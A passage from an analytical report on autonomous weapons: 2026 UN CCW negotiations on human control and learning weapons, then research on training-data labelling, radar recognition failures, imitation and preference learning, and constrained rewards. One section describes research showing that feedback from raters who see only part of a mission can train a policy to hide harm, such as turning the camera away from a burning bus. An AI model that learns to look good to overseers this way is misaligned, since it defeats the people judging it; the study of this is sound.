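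The 2023 version of the directive may not last, because the president ordered an update due in September 2026. Sari's 2026 paper still cites the 2023 version, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The directive is an internal order, so the department can drop any of these requirements without a vote in Congress.

### How the UN text changed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible instrument. The Dutch chair kept revising a draft that delegates called the rolling text. The UN's disarmament office lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026,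 a draft report from July, a revision dated 3 September and the final report (UNODA, 2026).

The group adopted the report on the night of 4 to 5 September. The report was not yet public when AFP covered the agreement in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates discussed its contents a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, published a list of what the group had removed. The table compares these accounts with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December.

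| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026, as delegates and observers described it |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", with control exercised directly or indirectly |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Mission parameters | The system must not significantly modify them without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | Limit absent |
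| Legal review of a weapon | States should conduct one | Kept, with wording adjusted to states' differing obligations |
| Review of modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | Absent |
| Testing | Tests, including realistic simulations | Technical details absent |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities and limits are understood | It must be possible to understand its use and effects |
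| Data bias and automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate both "as much as possible" | Safeguards on bias still in the draft of 3 September, and not among the reported deletions |
| Interfaces | States should provide understandable ones | Not among the reported deletions |

The launcher aircraft would fall within the report's scope. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that what matters is what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. Like the American directive, the report covers weapons that pick their own targets within a class, but not those that attack only a specific group their users have identified. The capability test may cover more weapons, however, since one with an autonomous mode would seem to count even if its crew has orders never to use that mode.

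### Control and human judgement

The dispute over the human role centred on paragraph 36 of the draft report, which is unrelated to the treaty's Article 36. The United States had opposed the December wording before it reached that draft. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, summarises the US argument in 2025 that human control was a new term, that humanitarian law did not require it, and that states understood it differently. The United States also argued that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to set out existing law in detail instead, along with practical measures for complying with it.

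Israel's delegate made a related objection in the September session. She said that coupling the two words invites people to read them as continuous human control while the weapon operates. In practice, people might exercise judgement through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. The chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and states accepted it.

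The British delegate attached a meaning to the change in word order. In her account, the law requires people to judge an attack's expected effects and military advantage. She described control as the measures that put those judgements into effect, some of which apply to the machine. The launcher aircraft's geographic limit would therefore be a form of control even with nobody watching. The officer would make the required judgement before launch by determining that the expected effects are lawful.

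One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is strong for missile defence but weaker for an aircraft that spends two hours looking for trucks, because an operator with a working radio link would often have time to intervene.

The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but said people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Canada also accepted indirect control, exercised before or during an attack. So states with quite different aims now accept that decisions made in advance can be part of control. But Britain and the ICRC still describe a judgement about a particular attack.

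They disagreed more about the practical measures. In December, these included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The launcher aircraft has the first three limits, but the officer set no maximum number of strikes. By the September session, the chair's text no longer included the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Ireland, Egypt and Portugal asked for it back. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary, although their details would vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, so on its reading an air force might justify a flight with no limit on strikes by drawing a small search area. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

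The December draft also had a sentence applying all its prohibitions, requirements and measures to the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report does not mention design and development, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. A government can point to good design as part of its control over a weapon, but the report no longer includes an instruction for developers to take its rules into account.

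The chair deleted another clause on making weapons because of a dispute over its wording. The December text said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

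### Learning in service and changes to the weapon

Two provisions in the December draft dealt with weapons that change after approval. The first would have stopped a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. The second would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

Suppose the launcher aircraft keeps learning in service. It might extend its own search area or add fuel tankers to its list of targets. The first provision clearly covers both changes. But it might also keep "launcher" as its only target and, after seeing new camouflage, start classifying cranes as launchers. Whether this changes a mission parameter is debatable, because the officer's instruction is still to attack launchers. The second provision would cover this change if it were large enough, because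 the change affects how the weapon identifies targets.

Together, the provisions would have allowed online learning but made it awkward. A state would have had to either repeat its review whenever learning significantly changed the weapon's targeting or freeze the software between reviews. The simplest way to comply would probably have been to train the system offline and review each major update.

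Both provisions seem to have been dropped very late. In a statement dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to keep an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. The same day, Türkiye recorded its understanding that the clause, by then numbered 36(d), allowed autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had already authorised. A week later, France said the adopted report lacked, among other elements, legal reviews of modified systems and limits on changes to mission parameters. The United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

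Under a general rule in the December draft, states could not use an autonomous weapon if they were unable to anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The adopted report also restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. These rules could cover software that has changed since its last test, because an air force might find it hard to anticipate the software's effects. But they leave the air force to decide whether a change matters, whereas the lost provision would have required a review.

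### Reviews, tests, data and interfaces

The provision on legal review of a weapon before its first use remained, with stronger wording. The December text used "should" for states' duty to conduct reviews. By 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was describing paragraph 37, on legal reviews, as one of those that used "must". The change is smaller than it appears because the chair had reworded the provision to reflect states' differing obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations and denied that the wording reflected settled customary law.

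The requirement to understand the weapon became weaker. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood what a weapon could do, its limits and the effects to expect in different circumstances. States were to do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and by training commanders and operators. On 3 September the chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the text would now ensure only that the weapon can be understood. A test report showing that the launcher aircraft mistakes one crane in twenty for a launcher might satisfy the new wording even if the officer never read it, whereas the December wording would have required someone to check that the officer understood it.

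The July draft set more demanding testing requirements. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required tests in realistic and variable environments, and required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapon operates. The December draft contained none of those four terms. In September, some delegations objected that they were not agreed terms in humanitarian law, and the chair tried to keep them by explaining what they meant in this context. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text contains none of them.

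For the launcher aircraft, reliability would presumably have meant measured error rates, and traceability would have meant a record linking a strike to a software version and its training images. Developers can provide both with existing methods. Explainability is harder because a deep network's output doesn't include reasons that an officer could check. A state that opposed the word may have doubted that its weapons could meet the requirement.

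The clause on bias in data sets is one of the few in the December draft that directly concern training. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the drafters had chosen "prevent and mitigate" over an earlier formula that began with "detect, correct". Compliance with the earlier wording would have been easier to check, because detecting bias requires somebody to look for it. Neither version sets a standard for how much bias is acceptable. If 48,000 of the 50,000 training images show desert, the data set is biased towards desert, but that may be fine for an aircraft that flies only over desert.

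The December draft had a separate clause on automation bias, and it listed "understandable human-machine interfaces" among the means of promoting responsibility and avoiding unintended engagements. It did not specify who must be able to understand them or what they should show. The American requirement to give feedback on the weapon's status is only somewhat more specific. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed bias or interfaces among the provisions that were lost, so these clauses probably remained in some form.

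### Reservations and demands for more

States accepted the report partly because each could interpret it in its own way. Türkiye said that control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Russia considers human control important for compliance with the law but wants each state to choose its forms and methods, and sees no convincing case for additional rules. India warned against impeding research and development.

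The United States objected in 2025 to human control as a new standard, but later praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. The adopted wording met much of its objection by separating the two concepts and tying them to compliance with existing law. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

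The ICRC had wanted two additions that would have affected training directly. One would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of a person, or whose target profile (the set of characteristics the weapon treats as a target) represents people. Under this rule, annotators could still label people so that a weapon avoids them, but developers could not train it to attack them. The ICRC argued that such weapons would create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

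The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A classifier cannot detect that change if the bus looks the same throughout. The December draft had a version of this restriction, but it had been removed by July. The launcher aircraft would comply with both additions because its targets are military vehicles, even though its strikes may kill the vehicles' crews.

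There was also disagreement about which law the text should cover. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that both human rights law and humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that the September text refers only to humanitarian law, while the chair said it covers the international law applicable in armed conflict. Either scope is narrower than that of the December draft, which required compliance with international law in general. The difference would matter if a government gave its police a weapon developed for war, because police must normally treat lethal force as a last resort.

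### The mandate to 2028

By September, 76 states supported treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That is a majority, but a majority cannot overrule the other parties. At the parties' review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so on 21 November the conference settled on "develop".

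The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. They may propose a binding protocol, Anews reports, but they do not have to. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution in October calling for negotiations. The decision itself creates no new duties for developers or anyone else, which would require further agreement among states.

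France and the United States have both said that the review of modified weapons needs further work. The United States also suggested smaller groups to work on technical and legal questions, and a voluntary exchange of information about national practice. Such an exchange could show how governments decide whether a retrained weapon needs a new review. It would be less useful for checking whether they decide well, because Türkiye refuses to share its training data and other states probably will too.

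## Experiments on labels, demonstrations and operator feedback

Governments rarely share their training data, so nearly all the public evidence on how people teach these systems comes from outside weapon programmes. The experiments closest to such programmes use radar images of military vehicles and recordings of expert pilots. Most of the others use civilian vehicles, small drones or simulated robots.

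### Choosing the classes and labelling the images

Developers have to choose a set of labels before anyone can label an image. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a radar data set that sorts civilian vehicles into 4 classes, 21 subclasses and 40 types, with a similar number of images of each. A network trained to choose among those 40 types will assign one of them to every vehicle, even one that belongs to none of them. If the developers of the launcher aircraft use only "launcher", "lorry" and "crane", a fire engine with its ladder up will be labelled as one of the three. They could add "other", but then they would need images of other things. If they leave out "decoy", they have in effect accepted that the aircraft may shoot at decoys.

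Annotators then draw a box around each vehicle and pick a class. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) lists the usual mistakes as missed objects, badly placed boxes, wrong classes, and small or half-hidden objects that could be either of two things, and considers these errors often more important than improvements to the network. For a weapon, the type of error matters as well as the number. If an annotator misses a launcher, it counts as background and the network learns to overlook launchers, whereas if an annotator labels a crane "launcher", the network learns to attack cranes.

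*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes badly placed boxes to tired annotators. If that is right, a supervisor could find many of these boxes by checking each annotator's work separately. But one tired person who labelled all the snow images could make the classifier perform badly in snow without lowering its average score much.

Infrared images add another problem, because drones often carry both an ordinary camera and a thermal one, and the same vehicle appears in slightly different positions in the two images. A box drawn around the vehicle in one image is therefore misplaced in the other. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) treats every label carried over to the second sensor as faulty, and points out that the usual methods for repairing labels assume that many labels are correct.

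Annotators will also disagree, and the rule for settling disagreements affects what the aircraft attacks. Suppose three of five annotators call a blurred vehicle a launcher and two call it a lorry. Under a majority vote, the image enters the training set as a launcher, and training pushes p, the classifier's probability that the vehicle is a launcher, towards 1. The engineers could instead keep the split as a label of 0.6. The loss is then −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. With a strike threshold of 0.8, the aircraft would probably not fire at a similar vehicle. The engineers could also ask a missile specialist to decide, or discard the image. Discarding it makes the data cleaner, but the classifier is then not trained on hard cases.

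Annotators can usually label a launcher from an image, but the image may not show whether it is a lawful target, since the enemy may have abandoned it or its crew may have surrendered. Hua uses a military model of decision-making with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. According to Hua, using machines to detect potential targets is generally uncontroversial in law, but new legal questions arise when machines take over the value-laden judgements in the orient and decide stages.

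Training cannot supply facts that the image lacks. Suppose annotators knew the circumstances behind 1,000 near-identical images of launchers, and marked 900 as lawful targets and 100 as unlawful. The classifier cannot tell them apart, so its loss is lowest if it gives each a 0.9 probability of being lawful. With a threshold of 0.8, the aircraft would attack all 1,000, including the 100 marked as unlawful. Extra information, such as reports of surrenders, would help only if the aircraft also received it in flight.

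### Radar recognition in unfamiliar places

A network can learn the wrong thing from even a simple label such as "launcher" if the images are biased. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how far networks rely on the ground around a vehicle. SAR is synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. Researchers have used one SAR data set, MSTAR, for more than 25 years. It has images of ten military vehicles, and networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of the images.

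Shaya blacked out the middle of each MSTAR image, including the whole vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel frame of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Shaya then ran similar tests on ATRNet-STAR's 40 civilian vehicle types. For the "new scenes" below, Shaya trained the network on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it on images from a factory, a town and woodland. The figures are percentages of vehicles correctly identified, averaged over three training runs.

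| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The score of 90.8 per cent in familiar scenes is probably inflated, because the data set's builders split those images at random between training and testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates.

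The fall in accuracy in new scenes is the most worrying result for a weapon. An ordinary test would not have revealed it, because the network scored 96.8 per cent on images held back from its two training scenes and 22.8 per cent elsewhere. Hiding most of the background raised accuracy by eight points, which shows that the background caused some of the errors but not all of them. Its share remains somewhat uncertain because the square that Shaya left visible was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, so a good deal of ground still showed.

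Training on more radar data did not solve this. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than the original network did and scored only 16.8 per cent in new scenes. The two networks did equally well on whole images from familiar scenes, so anyone who compared only the standard scores would have missed the difference.

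Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. Shaya trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type and varied how steeply the radar looked down in them. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. The testers therefore also have to approve the launcher aircraft's flight altitude and approach.

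Another of Shaya's experiments tested incomplete image libraries. At a 45-degree gap, the network identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles correctly when it had no images of any type from the test angle. When it had such images for most types but not for a few, accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent, because the network mostly mistook them for the types that had them. Similarly, if an air force collected pictures of enemy launchers from every angle but pictures of cranes only from low angles, its network could become more likely to mistake a crane seen from steeply above for a launcher. Photographing military targets from more angles could therefore make the aircraft more dangerous to civilians if nobody photographed civilian vehicles from the same angles.

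These experiments do not give an error rate for any real weapon. They also do not measure how often a network would mistake a shed for a launcher, because each image contained exactly one vehicle from a known list.

### Why most detections can be false

The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says radar recognition systems should combine high detection rates with low false-alarm rates. How low the false-alarm rate should be depends on how rare the targets are.

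Suppose the launcher aircraft examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. It detects 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. On average it will make 9.5 true detections and 19.8 false ones, because 2 per cent of 990 is 19.8. Only 9.5 of its 29.3 detections, about 32 per cent, will be launchers. The general formula for this share is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

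where π is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

If a commander wants 90 per cent of detections to be launchers, the system can make only about 1.06 false detections for every 9.5 true ones. This requires a false-alarm rate near 0.11 per cent, almost twenty times lower than before.

People influence nearly every number in this calculation. Whoever writes the requirement may ask for 95 per cent detection, and engineers then choose the strike threshold. If a stricter threshold cut detection to 60 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.07 per cent to keep 90 per cent of detections correct. The definition of the class also matters, because if decoys count as launchers, some false detections are scored as correct.

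The officer's choice of search area also affects what share of detections are launchers, as in the earlier example with the lorries. On a military road with 10 launchers and 90 other vehicles, the original error rates give 9.5 true detections and 1.8 false ones, so 84 per cent of detections are launchers. Somebody in authority has to decide whether even 84 per cent is high enough to fire without a further check.

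This problem does not show up in a balanced test set. With 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the same aircraft would make 475 true detections and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its detections would be correct. Balanced sets are sensible for training and for comparing networks, but an official who saw only the 98 per cent figure could easily approve an aircraft that will mostly hit the wrong vehicles.

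Showing that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.11 per cent is also hard. To be 95 per cent confident, the testers would need to test about 2,800 vehicles other than launchers without a single false alarm. They would also need very accurate labels. If annotators had wrongly marked one crane in 200 as a launcher, these labelling errors would be several times more common than the false alarms the testers were trying to measure.

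The classifier's confidence cannot replace this calculation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground vehicle whose software reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure reflects the model's training objective and not necessarily the real world. The truck might be a set of cardboard wheels, or fog might be making the software classify every vehicle as a truck. Requiring high confidence before a strike offers little protection in such cases, because the software reports high confidence even though it is wrong.

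### Copying pilots' demonstrations

Operators can guide a weapon's behaviour as well as its perception, most directly by flying the mission themselves. In behaviour cloning, engineers record what the pilots' instruments showed and what the pilots did, then train a policy to take the same action in the same state. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that experts may have opinions on exactly how a system should do its task, and that realistic air combat may mean following doctrine and established tactics. Demonstrations can convey some of these preferences and practices without anyone having to write them down.

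The main weakness of cloning is that small errors build up. A cloned policy that drifts slightly off course reaches states the pilots were never in. It has no examples of what to do there, so it drifts further.

Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, measured this in simulation. They used recordings of expert pilots from Turkish Aerospace Industries to train policies to fly a simulated F-16 through two aerobatic manoeuvres. In the Split-S, a half roll followed by a dive into the opposite direction, the policy cloned from the recordings had a mean squared error of 0.154 in rotation rates. The team then let the policy fly, had a corrector take over when it strayed, added the corrections to the training data and retrained. After two rounds, the error was 0.011. In the chandelle, a climbing turn,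 the error rose from 0.015 to 0.020 after one round but fell to 0.005 after the second.

These are large improvements, but the corrector was an automatic controller, not a pilot. It could make corrections because the recordings gave a correct rotation rate for every moment. There is no such record for whether to fire at a half-hidden vehicle, so people would have to supply those corrections. The team also had a different purpose, which was to create a stand-in for scarce pilots when engineers evaluate aircraft designs.

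Their results also include a case of distribution shift. After the team adjusted it with a single demonstration, the policy could fly a different aircraft, but it failed to complete the manoeuvres when they made that aircraft heavier. They had to add reinforcement learning to correct this.

Demonstrations are also limited for decisions about force because they show what pilots did but not why. Suppose a pilot attacks one launcher but spares a similar one because a radio message reports friendly troops nearby. If the engineers recorded only the radar and camera, the training data won't show why the pilot treated the launchers differently, and the policy will learn some average of the two decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the goal behind a demonstration, has the same difficulty if the reason is missing from the data.

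### Learning from comparisons

Pilots may find it easier to recognise good flying than to explain it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes fast-jet experts' preferences as largely tacit, and therefore has them compare flights instead of writing rules. A rater sees two flights, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that each flight has a hidden score R and that

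P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If A's score is one point higher, the rater will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three points higher, about 95 per cent. Engineers fit a reward model, usually another network, so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then use it as the reward function in reinforcement learning, in place of a hand-written one.

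Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 points to every flight's score changes nothing, so the model has no score below which a flight is unacceptable. If a legal adviser thinks that two flights both include an unlawful strike, the adviser can pick the less bad one, but that choice doesn't record the adviser's view that both are unlawful. The engineers would have to include flights in which the aircraft never fired, or add a separate prohibition.

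*Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) reports that expert preferences helped engineers balance competing objectives when developing ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Research on flying style often uses simulated raters. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) used them in place of pilots, so its results do not show how consistent pilots' ratings would be.

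In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone policy using a human rater's judgements. The rater compared pairs of short simulated clips of a loop manoeuvre, giving 1,000 usable judgements in 1,064 comparisons and answering "I can't tell" for the rest. Labelling and training took less than five hours, and the resulting policy flew the loop on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. The rater had also written a conventional reward function for the same manoeuvre. Excluding ties, the rater's choices agreed with that function only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random choices.

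Merk and colleagues conclude that the written reward missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible, since the policy trained on the comparisons flew the loop. But with only one rater, it is difficult to tell whether the reward function was poor or the rater was inconsistent. The team leaves agreement between raters to future work.

Other researchers have blamed the raters. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that in two sets of human comparisons for a simulated robot task, 60 and 55 per cent of the comparisons contradicted the task's true reward. In a separate test with simulated four-legged robots, the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, and every comparison-based method did worse as the share of flipped labels approached half. At half, the labels contain no information, and above that they favour the worse behaviour.

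When a person's preference contradicts a score, either one may be wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, and in some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower score because the other looked clumsy. For a robot, either view may be reasonable. If experienced pilots kept preferring flights that destroyed fewer launchers, it would be safer for engineers to ask what the pilots had noticed before dismissing the preference as noise. The volunteers could also see each clip's score on the screen. In a weapon project, showing the scores might lead pilots to repeat the engineers' opinion instead of giving their own.

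More raters help if their mistakes are independent. A majority of five is right in about 99 per cent of comparisons if each rater errs 10 per cent of the time, but in only about 68 per cent if each errs 40 per cent of the time. Extra raters do not help when everyone misses the same thing, for instance because the video did not show it.

The drone experiment had a mild version of this problem. Raters could see the shape of the flight path but not its energy or rotation rates, and their judgement depended on the camera angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens always produces policies that look better than they are, that do unhelpful things to make a good impression, or both. Accounting for what the raters cannot see sometimes solves the problem, but in other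 realistic cases the feedback fits more than one goal, and collecting more of it cannot identify which one the raters had in mind.

Suppose pilots rate simulated missions against launchers from the aircraft's camera footage. If the camera turns away after each strike, they won't see a burning bus at the edge of the blast. Flights where the camera turns away early will appear to do less harm and get better ratings, so training will encourage turning away, even if no one intended it. Showing raters the wider scene from the simulator would remove this incentive, but only if the simulator includes the bus.

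### Corrections during training

An operator can watch the policy fly in a simulator and take over when it goes wrong, instead of comparing finished flights. This produces training examples for the situations the policy handles badly, but what the policy learns depends partly on when the operator takes over.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied late corrections in driving simulations and with a simulated humanoid. In their model, a supervisor adds up the machine's recent errors and intervenes once the total passes a threshold, which is higher for someone who is distracted or trusts the machine. They found that the machine generally learned less from late corrections than from prompt ones. For example, a driver who takes over just before a crash teaches the car how to avoid hitting a tree but not how to stay on the road. The human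 supervisors were sometimes late without being told to be, because some did not react in time and others waited to see whether the car would recover.

To address this, the researchers asked supervisors afterwards roughly how late they had intervened, and trained the policy to avoid the states that led up to an intervention. They report fewer crashes without a loss of performance. In the launcher example, an instructor who stops the aircraft only when it is about to fire at a crane teaches it to hold fire at the last second, but it may still approach cranes.

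Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Wang treated each correction as a comparison, assuming that the person preferred the corrected path to the planned one, though not necessarily to every other path. These comparisons were particularly good for inferring the person's goal. Comparisons based on the robot's behaviour just before the intervention were better for predicting when people would step in. Using both kinds together worked well, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

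Wang also notes that people's interventions do not always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing. A lack of corrections is therefore weak evidence of approval. An instructor who lets a strike go ahead may have judged it lawful, or may have been looking at another screen. A training program that counts both as approval will treat inattention as guidance from an end user.

### Decisions recorded before deployment

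Labels, comparisons and corrections turn human judgement into numbers that a commander is unlikely to see. Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a document that commanders would write and sign themselves. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, technical experts, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would run the weapon through simulated missions, slowing down those too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that last for days. The commander would then decide in advance what the weapon may do and under which conditions.

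Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive. Five concern the weapon and its use: its capabilities, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the authorised missions, safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged platform. The other four are the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the weapon must record for later review. For the launcher aircraft, the commander might authorise flights only over desert and forbid missions where fewer than 90 per cent of detections are likely to be launchers. Somebody would then have to do the base-rate calculation before take-off.

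Devitt compares a commander's directive to a patient's consent, and argues that the directive is only as good as the information behind it, so a commander who received partial information could not be morally responsible for the outcome.

Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not foresee. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. Like Hughes's comparison with golf carts, this reply works for a boundary on a map but much less well for a learned category such as "launcher".

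Devitt's chapter proposes a method but reports no test of it, so the case for these directives rests on argument and on an analogy to a practice with a poor record. An experiment would not be hard to design. Commanders could write directives for a simulated mission and, some weeks later, decide individual cases from it without seeing what their directives would have done. The share of cases in which their decisions matched their directives would indicate how much of their judgement they had recorded in advance.

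## Experiments on rewards and constraints

Engineers can derive a reward from pilots' comparisons of flights, but in the air-combat projects described below they wrote the rewards by hand. The evidence comes from simulated aircraft, computer games and calculations for the launcher example, not from weapons in service.

### Turning a military goal into a number

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected discounted reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E means the average over the missions that the simulator generates. The constrained version keeps a second tally. At each step t the system also incurs a cost kₜ, and the training program looks for the highest expected reward among the policies that satisfy

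E[k₀ + γk₁ + γ²k₂ + …] ≤ L.

In the launcher example, the cost could be 1 whenever the aircraft hits something other than a launcher, and 0 otherwise. If we ignore γ, a limit of L = 0.1 allows an average of one wrong strike in ten flights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents constrained methods for systems in which safety is a design requirement rather than an optional penalty.

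The last column below shows a sensible division of the work, not an existing one.

| Quantity | In the launcher example | Who would set it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rₜ | Points for destroying a launcher | Engineers, based on the commander's requirement |
| Discount γ | How much later results count | Engineers |
| Cost kₜ | What counts as a wrong strike | Engineers and lawyers |
| Limit L | Average number of wrong strikes allowed per flight | A commander or senior official, with legal advice |
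| Average E | Which missions, terrain and traffic to train on | Whoever builds the simulator, with advice from users |

Even a technical setting such as the discount factor γ affects which outcomes the system learns to seek or avoid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) used γ = 0.99 for a simulated fighter pilot whose flying policies acted 50 times a second. A reward ten seconds ahead therefore counted for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, of its full value. That may do little harm in a gunfight between two aircraft. But with the same settings, even a very large penalty for a fire that spread from a burning launcher to a clinic a minute later would have almost no effect on training.

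Discounting also distorts the limit L, because a wrong strike late in the flight barely counts towards it. Engineers who want L to cap the number of wrong strikes per flight have to count them without the discount factor γ.

Lagrangian relaxation is a common way to train a policy under a limit. The program multiplies the number of wrong strikes by a penalty, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the penalty during training. It raises the penalty while the policy makes too many wrong strikes and lowers it when the policy is well within the limit. If the penalty settles at 90 points, the policy behaves much as if the engineers had set a fixed 90-point penalty. The advantage is that an official can state the limit in wrong strikes per flight, which a lawyer can understand and object to, and the program works out the points.

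The limit applies only to the average number of wrong strikes per flight, though. The aircraft would satisfy L = 0.1 if it made one wrong strike in every tenth flight, or if it made no mistakes in 99 flights and wrongly hit ten lorries in another. The limit also doesn't restrict the number of flights. An air force that sends out the aircraft a thousand times can expect up to a hundred wrong strikes, and more if real traffic is harder to classify than the simulator's.

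### The strike threshold inside the reward

When engineers write the penalty themselves, they also choose how sure the aircraft must be before it fires. Suppose a correct strike earns a points, a wrong one costs c, and holding fire earns 0. If p is the probability that an object is a launcher, a strike earns pa − (1 − p)c on average. This is greater than 0 when

p > c / (a + c).

| Correct strike earns (a) | Wrong strike costs (c) | Aircraft should fire when p exceeds | Wrong strikes at exactly that threshold |
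|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

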